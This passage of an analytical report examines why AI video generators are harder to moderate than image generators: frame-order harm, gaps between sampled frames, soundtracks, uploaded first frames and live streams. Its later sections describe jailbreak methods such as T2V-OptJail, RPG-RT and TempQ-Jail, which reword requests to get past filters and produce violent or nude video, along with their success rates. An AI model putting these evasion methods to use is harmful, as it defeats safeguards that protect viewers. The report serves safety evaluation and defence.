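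The harm judge was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model that received eight frames of each clip in order. Clips that scored above 0.5 counted as harmful. InternVL3-8B, a model from another family, agreed with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 81% of clips.

Cao and colleagues took 125 test prompts from the benchmark by Miao and colleagues, in two categories that apply only to video. "Sequential Action" covers actions whose single frames are benign while the sequence is not. "Coherent Contextual" covers harm that comes from linking elements over time, as with harmful subtitles. The main comparison uses 123 of these prompts, 52 sequential and 71 contextual. The team ran each plain prompt and three rewritten versions of it through LTX-Video, an open generator, with four random seeds each, which produced 1,968 clips.

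Of these, 107 passed the eight-frame check although the judge found them harmful. The team rendered them again with the same seeds and scored all 97 frames of each. On the 12 clips where they compared the two renderings, the scores matched exactly. In 35 of the 107 (33%), at least one unsampled frame was unsafe. The other 72 passed on every frame. Of the 107, 26 came from plain prompts, and 20 of those passed on every frame.

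For the 52 sequential actions, plain prompts had these success rates:

| What counts as success | Passes the 8 sampled frames | Passes all 97 frames |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One clip (208 clips) | 12.5% | 9.6% |
| At least one of four clips (52 prompts) | 32.7% | 25.0% |

None of the three kinds of rewriting did significantly better than the plain prompts. The team also ran plain prompts for 40 sequential actions through four other open generators, making one clip per action with each. Between 29% and 46% of each generator's clips fell in the gap. The comparable figure for LTX-Video, with one try per prompt, is 12.5%. The other generators apparently produced clips in the gap more than twice as often, although 40 clips per generator is a small sample.

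The threshold is the least reliable part of the measurement. Cao and colleagues generated 30 harmless clips, took the highest Q16 score in each, and set τ at the 95th percentile of those scores, so that the checker would block about 5% of harmless clips. With only 30 clips, that percentile depends on the two or three highest scores. When the team resampled the clips, the threshold ranged from 0.28 to 0.88. Across that range, the 32.7% in the table varies from 27% to 62%. The gap exists at every threshold they tried, but its size is uncertain by a factor of more than two. The split between 35 and 72 was calculated at a threshold of 0.45 and would probably change at a different one.

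To test whether a better per-frame checker would find something in the frames that Q16 passed, the team showed Qwen2.5-VL 29 saved clips from the strict gap, one frame at a time, and it flagged only 24% of them. They take this as evidence that a stronger image model doesn't close the gap. However, for sequential actions, they asked the model whether the single image showed something unsafe that "emerges only from the SEQUENCE of frames". One image can't show that, so the correct answer to the question as worded is always no. The model might well have flagged more if they had asked whether the frame showed violence, injury or danger.

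### Which harms fall into the gap

None of these rates is specific to violence. Cao and colleagues describe their material as accidents, hazards and self-harm, and they don't say how many of the 125 prompts involve violent acts. They also left out categories in which the harm lies in how something looks, because that harm doesn't need time to develop. Under the definition that Miao and colleagues use, self-harm counts as violence, but an accidental fall from a roof does not.

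Some violence, such as a shove, clearly fits the argument because it can look harmless in every frame. But at least one frame of a stabbing will probably show the blade going in or the wound, and a checker that scores that frame could stop the clip. The experiment doesn't show how many violent clips are of each kind. Violent clips show blood, wounds or weapons so often that probably only a minority are harmful solely because of the order of their frames.

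Depending on the wording, 29% to 44% of the sequential actions in the test produced the gap at least once in four tries, compared with 0% to 4% of the contextual prompts. None of the 284 clips from plain contextual prompts did. Cao and colleagues' explanation is that a sequential action breaks down into innocuous stages, which the generator only has to show one after another, while contextual harm depends on an invented link between things that have no natural connection.

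Miao and colleagues give several examples of harm over time, including a billboard that shows the first half of a swear word and then the second. To succeed, a generator must draw legible letters in the right order, and the judge must put the halves together. A failure at either step gives a zero, so the low rate doesn't mean that the frame checker works. In their 2024 tests, where clips didn't have to pass a frame checker, volunteers found harm in an average of 27% of contextual clips across the nine generators, and GPT-4o found it in 41%. GPT-4o's scores also matched the volunteers' less closely here than in any other category, with a correlation of 0.63, so automatic judges seem to be least reliable on this kind of harm.

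Miao and colleagues also found that Pika, Ying and Vidu produced harm that emerges across frames more often than the other commercial generators did. They attributed this to the three generators' greater skill at depicting continuous action, so more capable generators may produce more clips that are violent even though no single frame is.

### What shuffling does to the scores

Cao and colleagues tested whether X-CLIP is sensitive to frame order in practice by shuffling the frames of 168 real clips of people performing actions with a lot of movement, eight times per clip. The average match between clip and description was 0.2429 in the original order and 0.2430 after shuffling.

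They summarise the result with AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen original clip scores higher than a randomly chosen shuffled one, with ties counting as half. If three originals score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three shuffles score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the original scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. A checker that uses the highest frame score also gets exactly 0.5, because shuffling a clip's frames doesn't change their highest score. X-CLIP's AUC was 0.499.

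So X-CLIP behaved as if it were blind to frame order, though its design doesn't force it to. The choice of clips may have contributed. *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* (Lei, Berg and Bansal, 2022) found that a model trained on single frames could beat models trained on several, because most of the questions in popular video datasets can be answered from appearance alone. If one frame is enough to recognise an action, a scrambled clip still fits its description, and its score need not fall. A harder test would use questions that can be answered only from the order of the frames, as the *TimeBlind* benchmark (2026) does. With shuffled frames, GPT-5 scored only 3.0% on that benchmark's main measure. Cao and colleagues make no claim about encoders or clips beyond those they tested.

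Their harm judge's scores, by contrast, depended on frame order. When the team shuffled the frames, the average score fell from 0.522 to 0.318 for generated clips and from 0.757 to 0.455 for the successful attacks.

A shuffled video also flickers and jumps, which could lower the score even if the story doesn't matter. To test this, the team rescored 64 saved clips in four orders. One order kept pairs of neighbouring frames together and shuffled the pairs. Another played the frames backwards, which kept the movement smooth.

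| Order of the frames | Average harm score | Clips the judge called harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.679 | 87.5% |
| Shuffled in pairs | 0.580 | 71.9% |
| Fully shuffled | 0.506 | 60.9% |
| Reversed | 0.398 | 48.4% |

Reversing the clips lowered the score most, so broken movement can't be the whole explanation. The third row is a problem for the argument, though, because the proof concerns harmful clips that become harmless when shuffled, and the judge still called 61% of the shuffled clips harmful. Either the frames themselves contained some of the harm, or the judge was poor at detecting the change in order.

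### What people saw

A study with human viewers supports the second explanation. Cao and colleagues recruited 110 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them 61 clips from the gap and 64 harmless ones. Each person saw the clips in only one form, so nobody could compare a clip with its shuffled version. Participants rated each item from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the harmful content, and a rating above 50 counted as a decision to block.

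| What people saw | Gap clips blocked | Harmless clips blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video in order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight stills in order | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

By majority vote, viewers rated only 11% of the shuffled gap clips harmful, while the judge rated 54% of the same files harmful. So people see most of these shuffles as harmless, as the proof requires. The ratings also separated clips from their shuffles with an AUC of 0.84.

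The proof did not settle whether individual frames carry any warning sign. When people judged single frames, they blocked 5.4% of those from strict-gap clips, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 4.6% they blocked from harmless clips. They blocked 13.7% of frames from clips with an unsafe frame that was not sampled.

The wording of the question weakens this last comparison. It described harmful content in the same terms as the judge's instructions, which define harm in sequential actions as something that emerges only from the sequence. A person looking at one still could reasonably answer that it shows no such harm, however menacing it looks. The comparison between the original and reversed videos avoids this flaw because both are smoothly moving sequences. The fall from 70.6% to 12.9% is therefore the study's best evidence that the harm depends on the order of the frames.

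The clips also came from an unrepresentative source. The team drew the 61 from 64 saved clips, of which 54 came from an automated prompt search and none from plain prompts. People confirmed 87% of the judge's harmful verdicts on ordered videos, and Cao and colleagues use that share to correct their rates for plain prompts from 32.7% to 28.5% and from 25.0% to 21.8%. This correction assumes that the judge is equally accurate on clips from plain prompts, which the study didn't test.

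### A detector that reads order

Because the harm judge responds to frame order, Cao and colleagues also tried it as a moderator. It separated gap clips from shuffled versions of the same clips with an AUC of 0.74, while a per-frame checker can't do better than 0.5.

Cao and colleagues admit that this is partly circular. The clips are in the test because the same judge had called them harmful in their original order, so it was bound to score many of the originals highly. The test also differs from a moderator's task, which is to separate harmful videos from harmless ones when both are in their proper order. The user study gives a little evidence on that task, because the judge called none of its 64 harmless clips harmful. But those clips came from plainly harmless prompts, and a service would also have to handle stage fights, stunts and rescues from jetties. Cao and colleagues did not measure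 how often the detector would block such footage.

A provider that gives a vision-language model several frames in sequence can't assume that the model uses their order. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that shuffling the frames of videos that show people's emotions hardly changed the scores of several such models. Qwen3-VL's score rose slightly, from 0.551 to 0.554. Specialised vision models lost a great deal of accuracy on the shuffled frames, so the order did contain useful information.

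An attacker can also adapt. Cao and colleagues ran a search that favoured clips which stay harmful after shuffling, and the detector's AUC dropped to 0.52, barely better than chance. But harm that survives shuffling has to be visible in individual frames, where a per-frame checker can find it, so each check catches some of what the other misses. With both in place, the attacker still succeeded about 30% of the time.

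## What else makes video harder to moderate than a still image?

A per-frame checker can also miss violence that is obvious in a single frame, because a four-second clip has about a hundred frames and the checker may never score that one. The clip may also have a soundtrack, start from a picture the user supplied, or reach the viewer before any check has finished.

### Gaps between the sampled frames

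Cao and colleagues spaced the eight frames that their checker scored evenly over the 97 frames of each clip. If the first and last frames are among the eight, the other 89 lie in seven gaps, and the longest gap (rounding the fraction up) is

⌈(97 − 1) / (8 − 1)⌉ − 1 = 13 frames

The clips run for about four seconds at roughly 24 frames a second, so a 13-frame gap between the frames the checker examines lasts 0.54 seconds, long enough for a punch or a muzzle flash. A violent moment lasting six frames, or a quarter of a second, can start at 92 points in the clip, and 54 of those place it entirely inside a gap. If every starting point is equally likely, the checker misses it 59% of the time.

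The gaps between sampled frames widen in longer clips if the number of sampled frames stays the same. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that most video-language models sample a small, fixed number of frames, such as 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the longest stretch that such a model would skip at 24 frames a second. Two minutes is the maximum output length given for Runway's GWM-1 models in the article *Coherent, Interactive Worlds*.

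| Length of clip | 8 frames sampled | 16 frames sampled | 32 frames sampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 seconds | 0.54 s | 0.25 s | 0.13 s |
| 10 seconds | 1.4 s | 0.63 s | 0.29 s |
| 2 minutes | 17 s | 8.0 s | 3.8 s |

An entire fight can happen in a seventeen-second gap between sampled frames. A provider can avoid such long gaps by sampling at a fixed rate instead. Sampling two frames a second leaves gaps of at most half a second, but a two-minute clip then needs 240 checks.

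### Why checking every frame isn't free

Scoring all 97 frames would close the gaps, but it takes about twelve times as much computing as scoring eight and blocks more harmless clips.

Suppose that the checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames and that its errors on different frames are independent. Since one flagged frame is enough to block a clip, a harmless clip gets through only if all n of the checked frames pass, so

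P(harmless clip blocked) = 1 − 0.99^n

| Pictures checked | Blocked if errors are independent | Blocked if all frames err together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (a still image) | 1% | 1% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 1% |
| 97 | 62% | 1% |

A real checker falls somewhere between the two columns. Neighbouring frames look alike, so if the checker mistakes spilled wine for blood in one frame, it will probably do the same in the next. If errors came in runs of about 12 frames, the 97 frames would behave like eight independent ones, and the checker would block roughly 7.7% of harmless clips rather than 62%. The rate would also depend on the footage, because a trailer that cuts to a new scene every second gives the checker many more separate chances to err than one long shot of a man talking.

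A provider can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging a frame. Assuming again that errors are independent, a checker that blocks no more than 5% of harmless clips can wrongly flag at most 0.64% of frames if it scores eight per clip, but only 0.053% if it scores all 97. Raising the threshold enough to reach that lower rate would also make the checker miss more violent frames.

A video's safety score can depend on how many frames the checker scores. In the frame-order study, Cao and colleagues tested 64 harmful clips they had saved. Each clip's highest frame score averaged 0.307 over eight sampled frames and 0.456 over all 97, just above their threshold of 0.45. Part of that rise came from unsafe frames between the samples. But scoring more frames can raise a clip's highest score and never lower it, so harmless clips also tend to score closer to the threshold. Checking every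 frame would therefore probably block more harmless clips too, though the team did not measure how many.

Another option is to block a clip only if at least two frames are flagged. If each harmless frame has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, this cuts the share of harmless 97-frame clips that are blocked from 62% to 25%. The reduction would be smaller in practice, because a wrongly flagged frame tends to have a wrongly flagged neighbour. The rule would also pass a clip with just one unsafe frame.

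Blocking harmless videos matters commercially. According to gen-ai.news, Runway's policy change of November 2026 appeared to respond to filmmakers who found its moderation inconsistent or too restrictive for ordinary genre work. In OpenAI's own test, Sora 2's safeguards blocked 3% of harmless clips in the violence and gore category. Those clips came from red teamers' adversarial prompts, so the error rate may be lower for everyday requests.

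### What the soundtrack adds

Sound can change what a video depicts. A clip of a closed door at the end of an empty corridor could open a comedy if there is laughter behind the door, but it depicts a killing if the sounds are pleading and a gunshot. Because the frames are identical in both versions, a check that scores only frames can't tell them apart, even if it scores every one.

Speech is the easier part of a soundtrack to check, because software can transcribe it and run the text through the same kind of classifier used for prompts. OpenAI says it did this for Sora 2, and also checked the prompt, the frames and a written description of the scene. The output checks included a "reasoning monitor" that OpenAI trained to apply its content policies. The company used stricter thresholds for users it believed were under 18 and for clips in the app's public feed.

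OpenAI also set tighter rules for Sora than for its image generators. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), an OpenAI post from about a month before the app closed, attributes this to Sora's greater realism and the addition of motion and audio, but doesn't list the rules that changed. For audio, the post says that "perfect protections are difficult" and describes automatic scans of speech transcripts and blocks on music that imitates living artists or existing works.

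A transcript of speech leaves out screams, gunshots and, for the most part, tone of voice. OpenAI doesn't mention a separate check on these sounds in either account, though the written scene descriptions may have covered some of them. The published block rate of 95.10% for violence and gore measures the checks on frames, captions and transcripts together, so a system could reach that figure and still miss most of the violence that viewers can only hear.

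A video can be harmful as a whole even when its images and its words each pass a good check. For example, a clip might show a woman unlocking her front door while a calm voice mentions that she gets home at six and lives alone. Neither the frames nor the transcript contains a threat on its own, but anyone who watches with the sound on will understand the clip as a threat.

Automated judges have trouble recognising harm that picture and sound create together. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent generators that produce both picture and sound and accept text, images, audio and video as input. Three AI models, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, first judged the outputs, and all three agreed on only 62.29% of them. For yes-or-no verdicts, that means any two of the models agreed about 75% of the time on average. When people inspected the results, they found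 that the models had missed this combined harm.

The team therefore had three trained experts judge all 32,592 outputs. The experts agreed unanimously on 96.26%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.933. Kharlapenko and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.37 for graphic violence in still images, but their annotators sorted pictures by severity with hardly any guidance. The video experts decided whether each output showed the specific harm the request aimed for, across five categories, including violence and gore. The narrower question and the training probably account for much of the difference.

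By the experts' count, three open generators produced the intended harm for 73% to 92% of requests. Seedance 2.0, the only commercial service in the test, did so for 34%. Its rate varied a great deal with the kind of input:

| Input to Seedance 2.0 | Requests that produced the intended harm |
| --- | --- |
| Text and image | 37.4% |
| Text and audio | 52.6% |
| Text, audio and video | 65.9% |
| Image and audio | 20.9% |
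| Image, audio and video | 5.5% |

The requests with uploaded audio and those with an uploaded image contained different mixes of attacks, so the test doesn't establish that audio gets past the service's safeguards more easily. Combinations without text may have done so poorly because the service refused them, or because it had trouble interpreting them. The rates also combine all five harm categories rather than measuring violence alone.

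### When the user supplies the first frame

Many video services let the user upload a picture as the first frame and describe what should happen next. Both inputs can look harmless even when the resulting clip is violent, and the violence may develop seconds after the uploaded frame. An image editor also starts from an uploaded picture, but it returns a single picture, which the provider can check in full.

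*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of two hands next to a knife. Depending on the accompanying text, the hands chop vegetables with the knife or the person uses it for self-harm. The picture is the same in both requests, so a check on the picture alone has to accept both or refuse both.

Their benchmark has 392 pairs, each with a first frame and a text prompt, in ten categories of harm. For most categories, the team asked GPT-4 to describe suitable pictures, searched image and video collections for matches and removed unsuitable ones by hand. For each picture, GPT-4o then wrote a prompt that would lead to harmful footage, and people revised it. Violence usually involves two people, and the collections had too few suitable pictures of people together, so the team cut single people out of separate photographs and pasted them onto a shared background.

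Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o to score how unsafe several frames from each generated clip were. As a measure of quality, they used a second model to score how well the clip matched its text.

| Generator | Violence: unsafety | Violence: quality | All categories: unsafety | All categories: quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CogVideoX (open) | 64.7 | 54.2 | 44.5 | 66.8 |
| Open-Sora-Plan 1.2 (open) | 50.4 | 62.6 | 33.6 | 63.2 |
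| I2VGen-XL (open) | 46.1 | 45.3 | 31.0 | 50.1 |
| Gen-3 Turbo (Runway) | 16.2 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 46.9 |
| Kling 1.0 | 15.0 | 30.7 | 24.7 | 59.8 |

These are average scores, so 64.7 doesn't mean 64.7% of CogVideoX's clips were violent. The generators are also old, although the paper is recent. I2VGen-XL dates from 2023 and the other four from 2024.

On violence, the open generators scored well above the average for all ten categories. The commercial ones scored far lower, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the services' safeguards. But in the quality scores, both commercial generators matched the text only about half as well for violence as they did overall. This could be because the services blocked or softened violent requests in particular, or because they were bad at showing people fight. Gen-3 Turbo had trouble even with a harmless request for a woman dancing, so weak generation probably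 explains at least some of its low score.

Ma and colleagues then tested two published guardrails. LLaMA-Guard checked only the text of each request, and LLaVA-Guard checked only the first frame. In seven of the ten categories, presumably including violence, they failed about 80% of the time. They did better on the other three, self-harm, privacy and sexual content, but LLaMA-Guard still caught only about 35% of the self-harm requests.

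Ma and colleagues conclude that a guardrail that checks only one input can't give adequate protection. That must be true when both inputs are harmless on their own, but not all of the pairs are like that. They say that violent videos typically require a text or a first frame with harmful implications, and the self-harm text in the knife example is openly harmful. A better text filter could have stopped such requests without checking the first frame. LLaMA-Guard's developers built it for chatbot conversations, so part of the 80% may reflect a poor fit with video prompts.

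A single model that checks the whole request can still miss many harmful ones. Jiang and colleagues tested two models that accept text, images, audio and video together. Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model, caught 58% of harmful requests that combined text and an image. GuardReasoner-Omni, which was built for safety checks, caught 71%.

The researchers also added harmless material in other forms to requests with one harmful part. Qwen3-Omni's detection rate fell from 79% to 60%, and GuardReasoner-Omni's fell from 73% to 56%, although the harmful part had not changed. Of 550 harmless requests, Qwen3-Omni wrongly flagged 10% and GuardReasoner-Omni 24%.

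A provider can avoid some of these problems by limiting uploads. When Sora 2 launched in September 2025, OpenAI restricted uploads of images that contained a photorealistic person and did not accept video uploads. In the March 2026 post, OpenAI announced that users could now upload photographs of family and friends if they confirmed that everyone shown had consented. The company said that it applied particularly strict safeguards to the resulting videos, and even stricter ones if anyone in the photograph looked young. OpenAI was mainly worried about misuse of people's likenesses, but according to the launch document, extra classifiers also checked videos of real people for graphic violence.

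### Live video

A service that delivers finished clips can withhold each one until the output check is complete, but a live service shows each frame almost as soon as it is generated, so waiting for the check would delay the stream.

Most video generators refine all the frames of a clip together, so the clip can't be watched until the end of the process. Runway's *Towards Instant Video Generation* describes models that instead generate frames one at a time from a first frame and a caption, and decode picture and sound along the way. The GWM-1 models also work frame by frame and respond to the user's controls while the video runs, so checking the opening prompt doesn't cover everything the user asks for. PetaPixel's *This AI Model Creates Video in Real Time* (2026) raises the possibility of live broadcasts with AI characters that react to events. An audience, rather than one user, could then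 see a violent frame before the provider had checked it.

Runway has published the most detailed plan for this problem. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026), a post on the company's site dated 16 September, describes a system that checks the inputs before starting the stream. While the user watches, Runway sends frames to CoPE-B, a classifier from the company Zentropi, and stops the stream if the classifier finds a problem. Runway chose CoPE-B mainly for its speed. The model has 25.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 3.8 billion at a time, which makes it about as fast as a much smaller model.

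Runway says that the review takes less than half a second on average. Its post gives two different figures for how long a viewer might see forbidden footage, "less than a second" in one place and less than half a second in another. The exposure lasts until Runway sends the next frame for review and finishes reviewing it. If Runway sent a frame every half second and each review took another half second, a viewer would see between 0.5 and 1 second of forbidden footage. The post doesn't give the interval between frames or the time of the slowest reviews, so outsiders can't calculate the worst case.

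At 24 frames a second, half a second is 12 frames, almost the same as the longest gap between sampled frames when eight are checked from a four-second clip. A violent act can start and finish in that time. Stopping the stream would spare the viewer most of a long torture scene, but a gunshot to the head would be over before the classifier responded.

Runway checks the complete video again before the user can download or share it. McDowell explains that a frame can seem fine by itself but be a problem in the context of the full video, which is the same difficulty faced by moderators that ignore the order of frames. The second check can stop such a clip from spreading through Runway's own tools, but the user has already watched the stream by then, and the check can't prevent screen recording.

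The post describes the live check as covering frames and doesn't mention sound, although Runway's real-time models produce it. A spoken threat or a scream might therefore go unchecked until the final review, if that review covers audio.

False alarms are also more disruptive in a stream, because each one would cut off a user in the middle of a scene. With two checks a second and a 1% error rate, a harmless two-minute stream would have a 91% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. The true figure would be lower because successive frames are alike.

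All the evidence on this system comes from Runway. McDowell reports that in the company's tests, the system blocked most problematic content at the input stage, but some borderline requests produced glimpses of prohibited material before the stream stopped. His only example is nudity, and he gives no success rates for violence or anything else. The post presents the system as preparation for more powerful real-time models Runway planned to release in the following months.

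A provider could also delay the stream by a second, as broadcasters do with some live television, so that the review finishes before anyone sees the frames. That might suit a broadcast, but in a game or a conversation with an AI character, a second's lag after every action would defeat much of the purpose of generating the video live.

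## Do attacks designed for image generators work on video generators?

Some image attacks work on video generators, but how well they work depends heavily on the test setup. In one comparison, an image attack called DACA produced far fewer harmful clips than the benchmark's unaltered prompts. In another, it produced violence more often than four attacks built for video. The general approach behind image attacks transfers better than any particular attack, but researchers have had to adapt it because each try on a video generator costs much more.

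### How image attacks look for a wording

An attack on an image generator usually starts with a request that the prompt filter refuses. The attacker then looks for a different wording that passes the filter and still produces the intended picture. A wording further from the original is more likely to pass but less likely to produce that picture.

Token search, used in the well-known SneakyPrompt (2024), changes a few words or word fragments ("tokens") at a time and keeps the changes that best serve both aims. Other attacks, such as DACA (2023), use a language model to rewrite the request in ordinary sentences. A trained attacker is a network that gets better at writing adversarial prompts by training on the results of earlier tries. Results from before 2025 are mostly of historical interest, because companies have since replaced many of the image models and filters involved.

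*PLA* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a trained attacker with 30 violent prompts on three open image generators from the Stable Diffusion family. A list of forbidden words and an automatic image checker protected each generator. The table shows the results for SDXL, the newest of the three, averaged over three image checkers.

| Attack | Success with one image | Success with at least one of four images |
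| --- | --- | --- |
| SneakyPrompt (2024) | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion (2024) | 50.6% | 75.5% |
| PLA, better of two versions | 73.3% | 89.0% |

Three extra tries more than doubled SneakyPrompt's success rate but raised PLA's by only about a fifth. If each PLA image had an independent 73.3% chance of success, four tries would have worked for 99.5% of prompts. Only 89% did, so some prompts must have failed nearly every time.

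The team also tested 20 violent prompts on two online services, with four images per prompt and six human judges. PLA succeeded for 70% of prompts on Stability.ai and 52% on DALL·E 3, where it was little better than an older attack, Ring-A-Bell, at 51%. With only 20 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the 52% rate is roughly 32% to 72%.

### What changes when the output is a clip

The most obvious difference is that each attempt costs more and takes longer. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports how many images several attacks needed. SneakyPrompt used 1,500, the paper's own trained attacker, RPG-RT, used 9,000, and FLIRT used 30,000. At Cloudflare's price of 60 cents for a five-second clip, the same numbers of videos would cost $900, $5,400 and $18,000. Generating RPG-RT's 9,000 images took 13.5 hours, or 5.4 seconds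 each. Generating 9,000 videos one after another would take twelve and a half days if each took two minutes.

In a video, the intended meaning also has to last. Unlike an image, a clip can show a beating for a few frames and then drift into something harmless, so some video studies count an attack as successful only if the harmful content persists. In one test described below, this stricter count lowered an attack's success rate from 77% to 57%. However, it leaves out some clips that a provider would want to block, such as one showing a gunshot to the head that takes a quarter of a second.

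An attacker can save money by using still images to search for prompts that work and generating video only at the end. A still can show whether a wording produces blood or a weapon, but checking whether a raised fist lands requires video.

*T2VAttack* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that image attacks adapted to video have only a marginal effect, but it studies attacks that degrade a clip's quality, not attacks that elicit violence.

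### A search that scores whole clips

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *T2V-OptJail*, adapted the search for prompt wordings to video. A language model proposes a new prompt, the target system generates a clip, and a score determines which prompt to develop further. A prompt scores higher if it gets past the safeguards and if the forbidden scene fills more of the clip. It also scores higher if the new prompt, and a caption that another model writes for the finished clip, stay close in meaning to the original request.

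The part of the score that an image attack doesn't need is the share of matching frames:

J = (frames that resemble the original request) / (all frames in the clip)

If a beating fills 30 frames out of 100, J is 0.3. Shuffling the frames leaves J unchanged, so this measure can't steer the search towards violence that appears only in the order of the frames. The caption could, but only if the captioning model detects the order.

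Liu and colleagues also score several slight rewordings of each candidate prompt and average the results. A single successful clip may be due to luck or exact wording, so a prompt whose close variants also work is more reliable. By human ratings, averaging over variants raised the success rate by 4.3 percentage points on Pika and Luma and by 6.3 on Open-Sora. Each variant needs its own clip, so part of the gain may come from generating more clips.

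The test used 700 prompts from *T2VSafetyBench*, 50 in each of 14 categories, on four generators. Liu and colleagues followed the benchmark's procedure for human judging, so their violence and gore figures can be set beside those that Miao and colleagues published for the benchmark's own prompts:

| Generator | Violence: benchmark's prompts | Violence: T2V-OptJail | Gore: benchmark's prompts | Gore: T2V-OptJail |
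| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-Sora 1.1 | 88.9% | 90% | 75.4% | 76% |
| Pika 1.5 | 71.1% | 74% | 70.5% | 72% |
| Kling | 31.1% | 40% | 47.5% | 50% |
| Luma | 20.0% | 34% | 37.7% | 38% |

The attack seems to have added very little on gore, and little on violence except on Kling and Luma. This comparison is rough because the tests used different samples of prompts and the services may have changed between tests. With about 50 prompts on each side, even the 14-point difference on Luma could be chance. The gains were probably small because Open-Sora and Pika already produced violence for most plain requests, which left the attack little room to improve.

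Open-Sora has no filters, so Liu and colleagues added one for prompts and one for frames. With both filters, the violence rate was still 90%, about the same as in the earlier test without them. Either the filters stopped little violence or the search fully compensated for what they blocked.

T2V-OptJail's advantage is clearer across all 14 categories. On Open-Sora, human judges found harmful clips for 68.7% of prompts with T2V-OptJail and 58.7% with the benchmark's original prompts. On Kling, the figures were 36.1% and 26.7%. DACA, the image attack in the comparison, reached only 24.0% on Open-Sora and 6.1% on Kling, so its rewriting made the prompts much less effective.

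However, these rates count only the final prompt for each request and leave out the clips generated during the search. At Cloudflare's price, a search with ten rounds of five clips each would cost $30 before the final prompt is tried, while a single try of a plain prompt costs 60 cents. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the extra queries as a limitation and suggest searching on a free local model instead.

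### An attacker trained on single frames

RPG-RT trains a language model to rewrite requests, so it doesn't need a new search for each one. During training, the model writes several versions of each request, and the target system either refuses each version or returns a harmless or harmful picture. The developers pair the versions by these results and train the model to prefer the one that did better. They don't rank a harmless picture above a refusal, because a refusal suggests that the picture would have been harmful. After training, the model can rewrite a new request in about two seconds without querying the target.

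Cao and colleagues tested whether attacks could make image generators produce violent images. They used 30 prompts, generated 30 images per prompt, and used Q16 to judge the results. Against the text filter GuardT2I, the RPG-RT attack produced violent images in 46.6% of generations, barely more than SneakyPrompt's 44.3%. Against an image model designed to steer its output away from unsafe content, RPG-RT reached 62.4%, compared with 28.3% for the next best attack.

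To apply RPG-RT to the video generator Open-Sora, the team trained it on individual frames and generated full videos only for the final evaluation. They tested nudity, with these results:

| Attack | Success rate on Open-Sora (nudity) |
| --- | --- |
| SneakyPrompt | 18.7% |
| FLIRT | 23.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 35.3% |
| RPG-RT | 67.3% |

All four attacks were designed for image generators, so the results are direct evidence that such attacks can produce forbidden video. But the comparison doesn't include unaltered prompts, so it doesn't show whether the three weaker attacks made the prompts more effective or, like DACA in the previous test, less effective. The team also doesn't mention adding a filter to Open-Sora, so the result may only show that the prompts got the model to draw nudity.

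Nudity is also an easier case than violence for an attacker trained on single frames, because violence depends more on movement, which single frames don't show. The 67% figure for nudity may therefore not hold for violence.

### Choosing which prompts to try

If clips are expensive, an attacker with dozens of candidate prompts needs to know which to try first. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rank the candidates in *TempQ-Jail*, a study from September. They collect prompts from several methods, including ones modelled on DACA and T2V-OptJail, and use a small network to predict whether each prompt will pass the filter, whether the clip will look harmful and whether the harm will last. They then submit up to ten prompts, most promising first, and stop at the first success.

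The method multiplies most of a prompt's score by the estimated chance that the prompt will pass the filter. With invented numbers, a prompt with a 90% chance of passing and a harm score of 0.1 gets 0.09, while one with a 50% chance and a harm score of 0.6 gets 0.30 and goes first. An attacker who considered only the chance of passing would choose the 90% prompt, despite its lower score.

Fang and colleagues tested seven methods on CogVideoX-5B, an open generator, behind their own text filter. A try succeeded if it passed the filter and the video showed the intended harm and sustained it. The table gives the share of requests with at least one success in the first five tries.

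| Attack | Violence | Gore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DACA (designed for images) | 49% | 7% |
| T2V-OptJail | 47% | 41% |
| Four other video attacks | 13% to 24% | 0% to 8% |
| TempQ-Jail | 57% | 27% |

On violence, the image attack did as well as T2V-OptJail and at least twice as well as the other four video attacks, but it nearly always failed on gore. The test had only 70 requests across six categories, an average of about 12 per category, so a single request could account for the eight-point gap between TempQ-Jail and DACA on violence.

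DACA's strong result contradicts the T2V-OptJail paper, where DACA did far worse than T2V-OptJail on every generator. The rules of the TempQ-Jail test are a more likely explanation than unfamiliarity with the methods, because Jiayang Liu, the first author of the T2V-OptJail paper, also worked on TempQ-Jail. Each method had to supply a fixed list of prompts in advance, so T2V-OptJail apparently lost its main advantage, which is learning from clips as it goes. DACA got up to ten tries per request rather than one final prompt. The generator and filter were also different, and Fang and colleagues dropped 20 of the original 90 requests because some methods couldn't supply ten usable prompts for them.

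In 72.7% of DACA's attempts, the filter accepted the prompt but the generator returned a harmless clip. One of the video attacks was never blocked, yet only 2.2% of its attempts succeeded. TempQ-Jail had 12.7% of its attempts blocked and succeeded in 11.0%. Potter and colleagues also found that their disguised prompts often passed the filter but produced harmless footage. At least with a generator of this quality, rewording a request to pass the filter is evidently much easier than rewording it so that a video model can still follow it.

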